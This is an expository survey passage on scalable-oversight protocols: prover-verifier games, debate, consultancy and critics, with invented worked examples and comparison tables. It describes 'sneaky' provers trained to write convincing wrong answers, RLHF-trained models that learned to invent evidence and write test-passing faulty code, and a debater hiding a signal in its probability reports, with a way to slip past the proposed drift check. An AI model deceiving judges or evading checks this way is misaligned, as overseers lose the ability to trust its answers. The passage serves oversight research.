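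Barnes and Christiano noticed in their own debates that true claims can mislead when taken together, so they let the debaters also argue about which answer the claims supported. Li and colleagues' protocol has no such step, because everyone accepts the combining rule at the start. The two speakers in the *Kathāvatthu* could not have started this protocol, because neither would grant the conditional that the other's argument needed.

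## Helpful and sneaky provers: dishonesty assigned during training

The protocols with proofs have rules designed for a judge whose ability is taken as given. In a prover-verifier game, the judge is a model in training, called the verifier. Researchers assign a helpful prover to write correct solutions and a sneaky prover to write wrong ones that look right, and the verifier learns to tell them apart.

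Suppose the organiser wants a small model that can check timetables. During training, the helpful prover writes timetables without clashes, and the sneaky prover hides a double booking in each of its own. The small model scores one timetable at a time. The provers never see or answer each other's work, so the helpful prover can't point out the double bookings. The trainers can correct the small model only because they already know which timetables have clashes.

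In a debate, an honest speaker is supposed to expose lies to the judge. With helpful and sneaky provers, the verifier instead improves by training on many lies.

### One prover that always argues for yes

The original game, from *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), had only one prover. The prover earned a reward for getting the verifier to answer "yes" to every problem, whether or not that was right, and the verifier earned one for answering correctly. The prover's single incentive produces both helpful and sneaky behaviour, because both players are rewarded for the same verdict when the right answer is "yes", but the prover has to deceive the verifier when it is "no".

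Let *v* be the probability that the verifier gives to "yes" after reading the prover's message. The prover's loss is −log *v* on every problem. The verifier's loss is −log *v* when the right answer is yes and −log(1 − *v*) when it is no.

These losses produce a reliable check only if the players commit to their strategies in the right order. Suppose half the answers are yes, the verifier can't solve the problems alone, and the prover commits first. If the prover's messages separate the true cases from the false ones, the verifier might give "yes" a probability of 99% on the true cases and 1% on the false ones. The prover's average loss is then about 2.3, using natural logarithms. If the prover sends the same message every time, the verifier can do no better than 50% and the prover's loss falls to 0.69, so the prover does best by telling the verifier nothing.

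Anil and colleagues compared eight orders of play. They proved that reaching an equilibrium guarantees a complete and sound protocol only when the verifier commits first, before it sees the problem. If it sees the problem first, it can adopt the rule "always give this answer". If both players commit at the same time, such a protocol is one possible equilibrium, but so is a verifier that ignores the prover. The researchers still trained the players as if they moved at the same time, because the verifier-first version takes much more computation.

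In one experiment, the verifier had to decide whether a small image contained a plus sign of a particular colour. It could see only part of the image, so the prover told it where to look. When there was no such plus sign, the prover learned to point to the patch that most resembled one.

High accuracy in training can be misleading, because the verifier may have learned to detect a "tell", a habit of the prover's that happens to accompany false claims. To check for this, the researchers froze the verifier and kept training the prover against it. The verifier still accepted every true case and rejected every false one. Another verifier, trained with a prover that always cooperated, accepted every false case. The researchers' tables give this second verifier a precision of zero, which is impossible for a verifier that accepts all the true cases. Their captions use the term "specificity", the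 share of false cases rejected, which is presumably what the figure measures.

Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) showed in *Neural Interactive Proofs* that the theoretical result depends on restricting both players' strategies, for instance by not letting the prover vary its message at random. Without these restrictions, a valid protocol can exist, but reaching an equilibrium may be neither necessary nor sufficient for finding it. They propose letting the verifier ask questions over several rounds. In theory, this expands the class of problems the verifier can settle from NP to PSPACE, the same increase that Irving and his co-authors claimed for debate.

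### One model in two roles

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, adapted the game to language models and made dishonesty a separate role. One model plays both provers, and the researchers assign its role in the prompt. For the sneaky role, they announce a "dishonest mode" and ask for a subtle flaw that changes the answer, supposedly as a study aid.

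For a problem *x*, let *h* be the helpful solution and *s* the sneaky one. The verifier gives each solution a score *v* between 0 and 1, and *c* is 1 if the solution's final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. The verifier's reward is

R_V = −½ E[l(v(x, h), c(x, h))] − ½ E[l(v(x, s), c(x, s))]

Here E is the average over problems, and l is a classification loss, which is zero when the score equals *c*. The prover's reward is

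R_P = ½ E[r(v(x, h), c(x, h))] + ½ E[r(v(x, s), 1 − c(x, s))]

The second number inside r is 1 if the solution suits the prover's role, meaning a correct answer from the helpful prover or a wrong one from the sneaky prover. Any solution that suits the role must get a higher reward than any that doesn't. Among solutions that suit the role, those the verifier scores higher must get a higher reward.

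OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) gives solutions from both roles to a problem in which Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. The helpful prover correctly calculates that Shawna is 9 and her father is 45. In an early solution, the sneaky prover also gets 9 for Shawna's age, but then gives 5 times 9 as 36.

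The scores below are invented for illustration. If *v* is the verifier's score for an answer, the verifier's loss is −log *v* when the answer is correct and −log(1 − *v*) when it is wrong. The prover's reward is *v* if its answer fits its role (correct for a helpful prover, wrong for a sneaky one) and −1 otherwise.

| | Helpful solution (45) | Sneaky solution (36) | Same sneaky solution after the verifier retrains |
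|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier's score | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Verifier's loss | 0.11 | 0.92 | 0.11 |
| Prover's reward | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

The verifier's average loss is 0.51 before it retrains and 0.11 afterwards. The sneaky prover would earn −1 for writing the correct answer, 45, however convincing the solution was, so it has to find a different mistake to recover its reward. In a sneaky solution from round 3, every multiplication is correct, but the prover multiplies Aliya's age by five instead of three, which makes Shawna 15 and her father 75.

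Kirchner and colleagues prove that the verifier-led Stackelberg equilibria of this game are exactly those where completeness and soundness hold. If the verifier gave any wrong solution a score above zero, the sneaky prover would switch to that solution and the verifier's loss would rise. The proof assumes that provers are deterministic and can produce any solution. Neither is true of language models, and nothing guarantees that training will reach an equilibrium.

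### Training in rounds

The experiment used grade-school mathematics problems and models from the GPT-4 family, so it is now mainly of historical interest. Each round went as follows:

1. The researchers trained the verifier on equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions from the starting model and the provers of earlier rounds.
2. They trained the prover in both roles against that verifier, using a separate set of problems.
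3. They added the new solutions to the verifier's training data and returned both models to their original weights, so that only the data carried over.

The reward that worked best departs from the theory. The prover writes a batch of solutions to each problem. A solution that convinces the verifier less than the batch average gets a reward of −1, whether or not its answer suits the prover's role. For a solution that convinces the verifier more, the reward is its margin above the average, positive if the answer suits the role and negative if it doesn't.

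A reward closer to the theory gave worse results, apparently because the provers developed different styles. Throughout training, a tiny classifier could identify which prover had written a solution, so the verifier could learn to recognise the sneaky prover's style instead of its errors. This is the "tell" problem that Anil and colleagues had tried to rule out. With the reward the researchers preferred, the classifier identified the prover almost perfectly by the end of the first round but did no better than chance in the last.

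To test the verifiers, Kirchner and colleagues trained separate attackers under three different rewards. The attackers generally needed more training to fool verifiers from later rounds. After the initial round, no attacker fooled a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's pretraining compute within 8,000 training steps. When the verifier had a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute, two of the three attacks still worked until round 4. These results show that deception became harder, but the researchers acknowledge that three attacks are far from a complete test of soundness.

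The game also needs a verifier that is weaker than the prover, but not too much weaker. When the verifier had one ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power, training became unstable, and one solution to the problem about Shawna's father gave his age as 385 dollars. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust over the rounds. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier like itself, though they may also have chosen poor training settings for these sizes.

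### Forty-five seconds to check a solution

The game was meant to make solutions easier for people to check, a property Kirchner and colleagues call legibility. When they trained a prover only to get correct answers, it began solving each problem in several ways, and its solutions eventually became almost unreadable. According to OpenAI, people with limited time made nearly twice as many errors judging these solutions as judging those from less heavily trained provers.

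In the main human experiment, 75 people made 15,983 judgements, with 45 seconds for each solution and no calculator or scratch paper. Over the rounds, they became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, they judged these about as well as solutions from the starting model, which had learned from human-written mathematics but solved far fewer problems.

The wrong solutions in that experiment were the helpful prover's own mistakes. The evidence about deliberate deception comes from an earlier pilot with ten people, who had a minute to judge each solution. They caught fewer of the sneaky prover's errors in later rounds. But they judged the rounds in order over about a month, and Kirchner and colleagues warn that practice or tiredness may have affected the results. Practice should have made the later solutions easier to judge, so tiredness is the more likely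 problem.

If the decline is real, the game makes the verifier harder to fool and people easier to fool, as expected, because the verifier gets new training after each round and people don't. An organiser who relied on her own judgement would therefore be worse off facing a fully trained sneaky prover than an untrained one. She would benefit from the game only if she used the trained verifier or could be sure the helpful prover had written her timetable.

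The later sneaky solutions weren't all subtle. In one problem, Bart burns five logs a day from 1 November to 28 February, and each tree gives him 75 logs. A sneaky solution from round 3 counts 14 days in that period, works out that he needs 70 logs, and concludes that he must cut down 17 trees. The verifier gave this solution a high score, though most adults would notice that the period is about four months long. GPT-4's ratings suggest that the flaws did become more localised on average, leaving more of each solution sound.

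It is also unclear how much the assigned roles contributed. In another version of the game, the prover had no assigned role and earned its reward only by convincing the verifier, which then trained on the resulting mistakes. The verifier became harder to fool in this version too, though not with every type of attack. People didn't become significantly better at judging the solutions, but that result comes from the same flawed pilot, so the evidence that assigning a prover to deceive leads to clearer solutions is weak.

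### The cost of legibility and the decoupled game

The helpful prover got fewer answers right than the prover trained only for correctness. OpenAI says the game achieved half the improvement that training for correctness alone produced. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) put accuracy at about 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the prover trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call the difference a "legibility tax", but suggest it may be larger than necessary because their prover had to solve each problem and explain it in the same text.

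Kim and Lee separate solving a problem from presenting the solution. They first train a solver to get correct answers and then leave it unchanged. A faithful translator rewrites the solver's work so that the verifier can check it, keeping the same final answer. A sneaky translator sees the solver's work and the true answer, and writes a convincing case for a wrong answer. Because it is given the true answer, it doesn't have to solve the problem to know which answer to avoid.

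Let *w* be the solver's work, *t* the faithful translation and *t′* the sneaky one. With *f* equal to 1 if *t* and *w* have the same final answer, the translators' reward is

R_T = ½ E[r(v(x, t), f(w, t)) + r(v(x, t′), 1 − c(x, t′))]

The verifier's reward has the same form as before. Kim and Lee prove that the players are at a verifier-led equilibrium exactly when the faithful translator always keeps the solver's answer, the verifier accepts all of that translator's correct translations, and the verifier rejects every solution with a wrong answer.

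The faithful translator is therefore faithful to the solver, and has to defend the solver's answer even when it is wrong, much as a medieval respondent had to uphold a false positum. Kim and Lee tried to discourage convincing defences of wrong answers. When the solver is wrong, a translation that convinces the verifier more than average loses reward in proportion to the difference. But with four attempts per problem, this penalty can't exceed about 1.7, whereas a less convincing attempt loses 2, so the translator still does better by being more convincing than average.

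Kim and Lee used Llama-2-7b-chat for the solver and translators and the smaller Qwen2-1.5B for the verifier. The table shows accuracy on 1,024 test problems.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correct answers | 57.0% |
| Solver with faithful translator | 56.9% |
| Prover trained in an ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so it could hardly have changed the accuracy. It would be useful if it also made the solutions easier to check, but Kim and Lee didn't test that with people. The ordinary game also makes the legibility tax look unusually large, because its prover achieved only about 27% of the solver's improvement, compared with the half that OpenAI reported. Kim and Lee used different models and training methods, and they note that the lack of private reasoning before the written solution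 may have been another major cause of the loss.

Kim and Lee's own example raises doubts about the translations. A library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the task is to find the total. The solver correctly adds 42 and 126 to get 168. After eight rounds of training, the faithful translator gives 42 books for yesterday and 3 × 42 = 126 for today, then answers 168. The sneaky translator gives the same two steps and answers 126. Kim and Lee praise the faithful version for getting straight to the point, but it leaves out the addition, the one step that would show a reader why 168 is right and 126 is wrong.

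### Someone has to know the answers

Both versions of the game need problems with known answers, because the trainers have to tell the verifier which solutions are wrong and reward each prover for solutions that fit its role. Debate was meant for questions without known answers. Kirchner and colleagues hope that training on a wide range of problems with known answers would carry over to problems without them, but they trained on only one kind of problem and didn't test this.

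Their labels also cover only the final answer. A solution that reaches the right number by bad reasoning counts as correct, so training doesn't directly teach the verifier to reject it. *SPC* (2025) describes a way to label individual steps. A sneaky generator rewrites one step of a correct solution, and another model finishes the problem several times from the original step and several times from the altered one. The altered step counts as wrong if the original leads to success at least 75% of the time and the altered one never does. This locates the mistake but still requires a way to recognise a successful solution.

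Training also doesn't guarantee anything about a particular answer the model gives afterwards. Zhang and colleagues note that prover-verifier games have served mainly as a training method, and contrast these games with Self-Proving Models, in which a fixed, hand-specified verifier queries the trained model about each answer. That system requires soundness against every possible prover, whereas a learned verifier was exposed only to the deceptions that came up in training.

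### Deception that nobody assigned

Kirchner and colleagues define soundness only for sneaky provers from the same model family as the helpful one. They argue that a verifier only has to withstand the kind of model that will supply the answers. This is reasonable if the organiser controls which model writes her timetable, but a verifier that is sound in this sense might still fail against a more capable model or one trained differently.

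Even within one model family, a model that deceives without instructions may not use the tricks it uses when told to deceive. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied models trained in the ordinary way on human approval, or an automatic imitation of it, with no instruction to mislead. On questions about long passages, people with three minutes per answer accepted 41.0% of wrong answers before one version of this training and 65.1% afterwards. On programming problems, where they had ten minutes, the rate rose by 18.3 percentage points. The models had barely improved at the tasks, but they had learned to invent supporting evidence and to write faulty programs that passed the simple tests people tended to run.

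Wen and colleagues then tested a detector that uses a model's internal activity. It had almost perfectly identified flawed programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them, scoring 99.3% on a scale where chance is 50%. On the unintended deception, it did no better than chance. This shows that a detector can work well against assigned deception and still fail against the unassigned kind. It doesn't prove that verifiers from prover-verifier games would fail too, because the detector wasn't one of them.

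One result from Kirchner and colleagues is more encouraging. One of their three attackers was rewarded only for convincing the verifier, not for being wrong, which is close to the incentive in ordinary training on approval. The verifier with a hundredth of the prover's computing power withstood this attacker as well as the others. However, the attacker came from the same model family, worked on the same kind of arithmetic problem and had only 8,000 steps to find a weakness. Training on those problems would not have exposed a verifier to invented quotations or programs written to pass a particular set of tests.

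## One wrong answer under each role assignment

An organiser is booking a hall for three days. Last year it cost £5,000 a day. The venue has since raised its price by 20% and then offered her a 20% discount, and she asks an AI model for the total. The model answers in three steps:

1. Last year the hall cost £5,000 a day.
2. A 20% rise and a 20% discount cancel out, so the hall still costs £5,000 a day.
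3. Three days at £5,000 a day cost £15,000.

Step two is false. The rise takes the price to £6,000 a day, so the 20% discount is £1,200, which leaves £4,800 a day and a total of £14,400. Anyone can check this in a few seconds, but the error is easy to miss, so a lot depends on whether someone points it out to her.

### Who finds the false step

With a lone consultant, only the organiser has a reason to look for the mistake. A consultant that knows about the mistake can answer every question about the price by pointing to last year's genuine invoice. One that believes its own arithmetic will defend step two sincerely and sound much the same. Either way, the organiser sees three tidy lines and catches the error only if she does the sum herself.

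In a symmetric debate, a second model that has to defend £14,400 gains by attacking step two. The organiser sees two calculations, and a good opponent narrows the disagreement to which amount the 20% applies to. But if the second model were defending £14,000, it could expose the same mistake and win with another wrong total. Most experiments avoid this by making sure that one of the two answers is right, but nobody can ensure that when the right answer is unknown.

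A critic can say that step two is wrong without working out the total, and the organiser then has one line to check. If the critic is rewarded for any rejection, it has the same reason to attack a correct answer of £14,400, perhaps by asking whether the price includes tax. The objection gives the organiser a place to look, but she still has to find out whether anything is wrong there.

A Nyāya defender would have to state the general rule behind step two and give an example. He might say that whatever goes up and then down by the same amount ends where it began, like a lift that climbs three floors and descends three. This makes the mistake easy to see, because the rise and fall are equal percentages but different amounts. In vitaṇḍā the attacker could stop after pointing this out. In vāda he would also have to prove that the total isn't £15,000, which here takes one more line of arithmetic.

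Burley's version of obligationes handles this example surprisingly well. The opponent can defeat an impossible claim but not one that is merely false, and step two is impossible. Suppose the respondent accepts "After a 20% rise and then a 20% discount, a price of £5,000 is still £5,000". The opponent proposes that the rise gives £6,000 and that the discount brings this down to £4,800. Both are truths of arithmetic, so the respondent must grant them, which commits him to saying that £4,800 equals £5,000. If the model had misread last year's invoice instead, the false price would have been possible, and the respondent could have upheld it without contradicting himself.

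The protocols with proofs make Alice commit to each step. In doubly-efficient debate, Bob points to step two and the organiser checks only that step. In prover-estimator debate, he gives step two a low probability, and Alice gains nothing by disputing it. Li and colleagues' protocol works poorly for this calculation. The answer depends on all three steps, so its sensitivity is 3. With the limit set at 2, even the right calculation would fail. With the limit at 3, a Bob who picked steps at random would need twelve runs to be 99% sure of picking the false one, and the organiser could read all three steps in less time.

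In a prover-verifier game, a sneaky prover would write this solution on purpose. The trainers know that the answer is £14,400, so they mark the solution wrong and the verifier learns to score similar solutions lower. If the organiser later receives such a solution, she gets a score for all of it, and nobody points her to step two.

### The five strategies compared

The table extends this to all five dishonest strategies. E marks entries supported by experiments, P marks entries proved under stated assumptions, and A marks entries supported only by argument, including what follows from the rules.

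| Arrangement | Self-contradiction | Evasion | Flaw hidden in a long argument | Fluent wrong solution | Empty objections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obligationes (Burley) | Exposed (A) | Exposed (A) | Passes if time runs out first (A) | Passes if it could have been true (P) | Gain little (A) |
| Nyāya debate | Exposed (A) | Exposed (A) | Partly exposed (A) | Passes unless someone names the fallacy (A) | Penalised (A) |
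| Consultancy | Judge has to notice (A) | Often passes (E) | Usually passes (A) | Often passes (E) | Can't arise (A) |
| Symmetric debate | Opponent can point it out (A) | Works less often than in consultancy (E) | Can pass (E) | Mixed results (E) | May work (A) |
| Proposer and critic | Critic can point it out (A) | Critic can point it out (A) | Passes if the critic can't find it (A) | Often exposed, given an able critic and a judge who checks (E) | Can work, especially on a weak judge (E) |
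| Protocols with proofs | Exposed (P) | Ruled out by the fixed moves (P) | Exposed if Alice writes out every step or the argument is robust (P) | Exposed if the judge gets the small questions right (P) | Fail (P) |
| Prover-verifier games | Caught if training covered it (A) | Caught if training covered it (A) | Caught if training covered it (A) | Harder to get past the trained verifier (E) | Can't arise (A) |

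The row of Ps looks better than it is, because most of those proofs assume that the judge answers each small question correctly. Zhang and colleagues allow for a person who makes mistakes when carrying out a check, but anyone applying their protocol has to supply the error rate. The row also combines several protocols, none of which would get every entry on its own.

The Es also need careful interpretation because they come from different tasks and judges, and no published experiment seems to have tested all five strategies against a single arrangement. Self-contradiction, the fault that medieval and Indian writers studied most closely, has no E in its column.

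### Equal accuracy, different mistakes

Suppose a judge assesses 100 answers, of which 30 are wrong and 70 are right, under three arrangements. The counts below are invented.

| | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Accuracy | False acceptance | False rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultant | 24 of 30 | 3 of 70 | 73% | 80% | 4% |
| Critic paid for any win | 6 of 30 | 21 of 70 | 73% | 20% | 30% |
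| Critic also penalised for false faults | 7 of 30 | 3 of 70 | 90% | 23% | 4% |

The judge makes 27 mistakes with the consultant and 27 with the critic rewarded for any win, so accuracy is the same. But the judge accepts four in five wrong answers with the consultant and only one in five with the critic, and rejects more correct answers with the critic. The critic is therefore preferable when accepting a wrong answer is worse than rejecting a correct one, and the consultant is preferable when the reverse is true.

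If a person considers accepting a wrong answer *c* times as bad as rejecting a right one, the judge's mistakes have a total weight of 24*c* + 3 with the consultant and 6*c* + 21 with the critic rewarded for any win. This critic is therefore better than the consultant whenever *c* is greater than 1, but better than the penalised critic only if *c* is greater than 18. With the penalised critic, the judge accepts one more wrong answer, but accepts 74 answers in total instead of 55, and a slightly smaller share of them are wrong (9% against 11%).

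The penalty is the Nyāya rule against alleging faults that aren't there. The counts are invented, and they assume that someone can apply the rule correctly. Kenton and colleagues trained their critics in 2026 without such a penalty, so their results don't show how close a real critic would come to the last row.

Macro-F1, the measure Elasky and colleagues used, does separate the three arrangements, with scores of 0.57, 0.71 and 0.88. But it is an average, so it doesn't show where the gains were in their own experiments. On the three pairings that benefited from a critic, the F1 score for wrong answers rose 20.8 to 24.7 points over consultancy, while the score for right answers rose only 4 to 7.

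### Why published scores can't be ranked

Accuracy also depends on the share of answers that are wrong. Suppose everyone in the invented example behaves as before, so the judge's rates of false acceptance and false rejection stay the same. If half the answers are wrong, accuracy is 58% with the consultant and 75% with the critic rewarded for any win. If only one in ten is wrong, the ranking reverses, and accuracy is 88% with the consultant and 71% with the critic.

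How often a consultant defends a wrong answer depends on how its role is assigned. An assigned consultant does so half the time. In open consultancy, where the model chooses which answer to defend, the model that Kenton and colleagues used in 2024 was wrong on 12% of questions about a supplied text and 29% of questions with images. Most of the early debate studies used assigned consultancy, while *Confirmation bias* (2025) gave its participants open consultancy, either alone or with an added intervention.

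Accuracy also overstates the merit of a judge who always believes the answer the model picks. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) calls this arrangement OpenTrust. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the model, it would score above 90% on a sample of school mathematics problems.

They propose measuring the speaker's incentive instead, using the agent score difference, log *r* − log *w*. As in Roger's case for open consultancy, *r* is the judge's probability for the right answer after hearing a speaker argue for it, and *w* is the judge's probability for the wrong answer after hearing a speaker argue for that one. If *r* is 0.8 and *w* is 0.6, the difference is 0.29. It is positive whenever the speaker scores higher by arguing for the right answer, however often the model lies.

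Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried this on 100 school mathematics questions with GPT-4o-mini as judge, using a version of the measure that runs from −2 to 2. Debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42, the judge alone 1.24, and consultancy between 0.28 and 0.37. A single argument that the judge couldn't question scored 1.23, which led them to suggest that questioning a consultant makes a judge easier to manipulate. That may be right, but the consultants were also told that it didn't matter whether their arguments were correct, an instruction missing from the prompt for the single argument. The measure also relies on models that lie when told to, and a model that deceives for its own reasons may do it differently.

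Tasks and judges differ as well. In some tasks, judges need quotes from a story they can't read, while in others they need help finding a bad step in a proof they can see. Kenton and colleagues suspect that model judges are at a disadvantage in debates because their training mostly consists of answering questions directly. Before hearing any argument, two of the three judges that gained from a critic in Elasky's experiments tended to accept too many answers, while Claude Opus 4.5 rejected too many, so the same protocol corrected different mistakes.

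Even two false acceptance rates may not be comparable. Elasky and colleagues report wrong acceptances as a share of all tasks, while Wen and colleagues report them as a share of wrong answers. The consultant in the invented example would score 24% by the first method and 80% by the second. Sometimes the answer key is also wrong. Elasky's team found, through debate transcripts, that some programming problems in another benchmark had tests that didn't match the problem descriptions.

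### Several arrangements on the same programs

The obvious solution is to run different arrangements on the same tasks with the same models. Hammond and Adam-Day did this for several prover-verifier games and a form of debate. Their main task also resembles the hall example because it uses correct programs into which a model has inserted one subtle bug.

They took 4,877 programming problems with human-written solutions and had GPT-4o-mini alter a copy of each solution so that it still ran but failed at least one test. The median change was seven characters. GPT-4o then played the provers and GPT-4o-mini the verifier, which had to accept or reject each program. Over eight rounds, they fine-tuned each model on the exchanges in which it had earned a reward.

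The arrangements differed in who spoke and whether the verifier could ask questions:

- In the game that Anil and colleagues devised, one prover sends a single message and the verifier decides.
- In a neural interactive proof, the verifier questions one prover over several rounds.
- In the version with two provers, both have the same goal but can't communicate, so the verifier can compare their answers, like a detective interviewing suspects separately.
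- In debate, one prover argues for accepting the program and the other for rejecting it.

Every arrangement did somewhat better than a verifier trained alone. The two in which the verifier questioned provers with a common goal did best, improving accuracy by around 11%. This is surprising given the experiments with prompted models, because questioning a single prover who always argues for acceptance is very similar to consultancy. The results may differ because this verifier had trained on programs with known labels. Its prompt also stated that the prover would defend every program and that half the programs had a bug.

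Debate did worse because the verifier rejected too many correct programs. Hammond and Adam-Day attribute this to a difference in what the two debaters had to prove under the same rules. One had to show that a single line contained a bug, and the other had to show that no line did, which is much harder to argue. Their training method made the problem worse because it kept only the exchanges in which the verifier had judged correctly. A verifier that rejects nearly everything is right mostly when the program is bad, so the kept exchanges were mostly rejections, and the verifier learned to reject even more.

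They then changed the training by replacing the verifier's verdict with the true label in a share of the exchanges, starting at 80% and falling to zero. This removed most of the bias towards rejection, and the verifier trained alone became much more accurate. The average accuracy of the interactive arrangements changed little, rising for some and falling for others.

Hammond and Adam-Day also ran each test problem ten times and counted the problems on which the verifier was wrong every time. This count is closer to a measure of soundness than average accuracy is, because it finds bugs that get past the verifier reliably rather than occasionally. Under the original training, the version with two cooperating provers did best on this measure. When the researchers changed how they trained the verifier but kept the same task and models, every arrangement improved and debate did particularly well,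 which changed its standing relative to the others.

The other task was to tell whether two small graphs had the same structure, and only the setup with a single prover that the verifier could question helped. The verifier can pick a node in one graph and ask for its counterpart in the other. This strategy is impossible if the verifier can't ask questions and harder to learn with two provers, so the result reflects the task more than the role assignment.

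Hammond and Adam-Day acknowledge that two tasks are a narrow basis for comparing protocols. They didn't compare simultaneous with sequential speeches in debate, test versions in which the provers choose sides, or train with the more advanced methods their theory recommends. The models date from 2024, and a small model planted the bugs, so the study can't show how a verifier would handle a mistake that a strong prover designed to deceive it.

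### A later comparison with honest speakers

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared debate with an arrangement that lets speakers change their minds. They used 620 hard multiple-choice questions on which two strong models had disagreed and exactly one of the models was right. The judges were two much weaker models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B.

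| Arrangement | Average accuracy of the judge |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Double consultancy | 57.0% |
| Collaborative resolution | 62.1% |

In collaborative resolution, the speakers look for the point their disagreement depends on, and either may adopt the other's answer after each exchange. A model that had made the mistake about the hall could admit it, which the rules of most debate experiments forbid.

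Debate beat double consultancy in only four of the twelve combinations of question set, speakers and judge. Letting the speakers reply to each other raised the judge's accuracy by about two points in the 2024 experiments by Arnesen and colleagues, but here it lowered accuracy by almost eight points. The questions were visible to everyone and very difficult, so the judges may have found an argument between two experts harder to follow than two separate explanations.

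The success of collaborative resolution is less impressive than it looks. The speakers agreed on at least 96% of the questions, and GPT-4o-mini then accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases, so it did little judging of its own. A judge that always sided with the stronger model in each pair would have scored 64.6%, higher than any of the four arrangements.

Jiang and colleagues assume that the speakers are trying to get the answer right, and say that a dishonest speaker would be a problem for both debate and their own method. Their results are about helping a weak judge learn from honest experts who disagree, and don't show which arrangement would expose a speaker who knew that step two was false and kept quiet.

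### A harm that winning honestly doesn't prevent

All these comparisons count a right verdict as a success, but a speaker can mislead a judge while helping her reach one. Holland and colleagues give the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. The bridge is unsafe, and the debater arguing this also wants the judge to believe that neglected maintenance caused the damage. It can win with accurate evidence chosen to hint at poor maintenance. The judge then reaches the right verdict but also forms an unchallenged opinion about who is to blame. The opponent has little reason to object, because its reward depends only on the verdict about safety.

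They prove a version of this for doubly-efficient debate. The probabilities that Alice reports for the steps needn't be exact, so she can raise every one slightly if some hidden claim is true and lower every one slightly if it is false. Her chance of winning hardly changes as long as each shift is smaller than 1/(16*d*), where *d* is 150 times K, and K measures how much the final answer can change when individual judgments change.

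If Δ is the size of the shift and T the number of steps, the information she passes on grows at least in proportion to Δ²T, until the transcript reveals much of what there is to know about the hidden claim. With K equal to 1, the shift must stay below 1/2,400, or about 0.04 percentage points. Ignoring constants that the theorem doesn't specify, a signal this faint would need millions of steps to become clear, so the exact result is a concern mainly for very long computations. Choosing which evidence to present about a bridge is a much cruder signal and could work in a few sentences, but the theorem doesn't cover it.

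As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues also let Bob complain that Alice's reports have drifted in one direction. The judge compares her last N reports with human judgments and rules against her if the average difference is at least 1/(4*d*√N). With a hundred reports, this test detects a drift a tenth as large as the smallest error that would count against a single report. Under the theorem's conditions, an Alice who doesn't shift her reports still wins at least 60% of the debates she ought to win, while one whose shifts are large enough to fail the test wins less than 1%.

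The remedy requires the judge to check a series of steps instead of one. It also looks easy to get around. If Alice raised and lowered alternate reports in a fixed pattern, and reversed the pattern when the hidden claim was false, the average would stay near zero and the test would not detect the pattern. Holland and colleagues claim only to limit the strategy they analysed, and they have tested neither the attack nor the remedy on real models.
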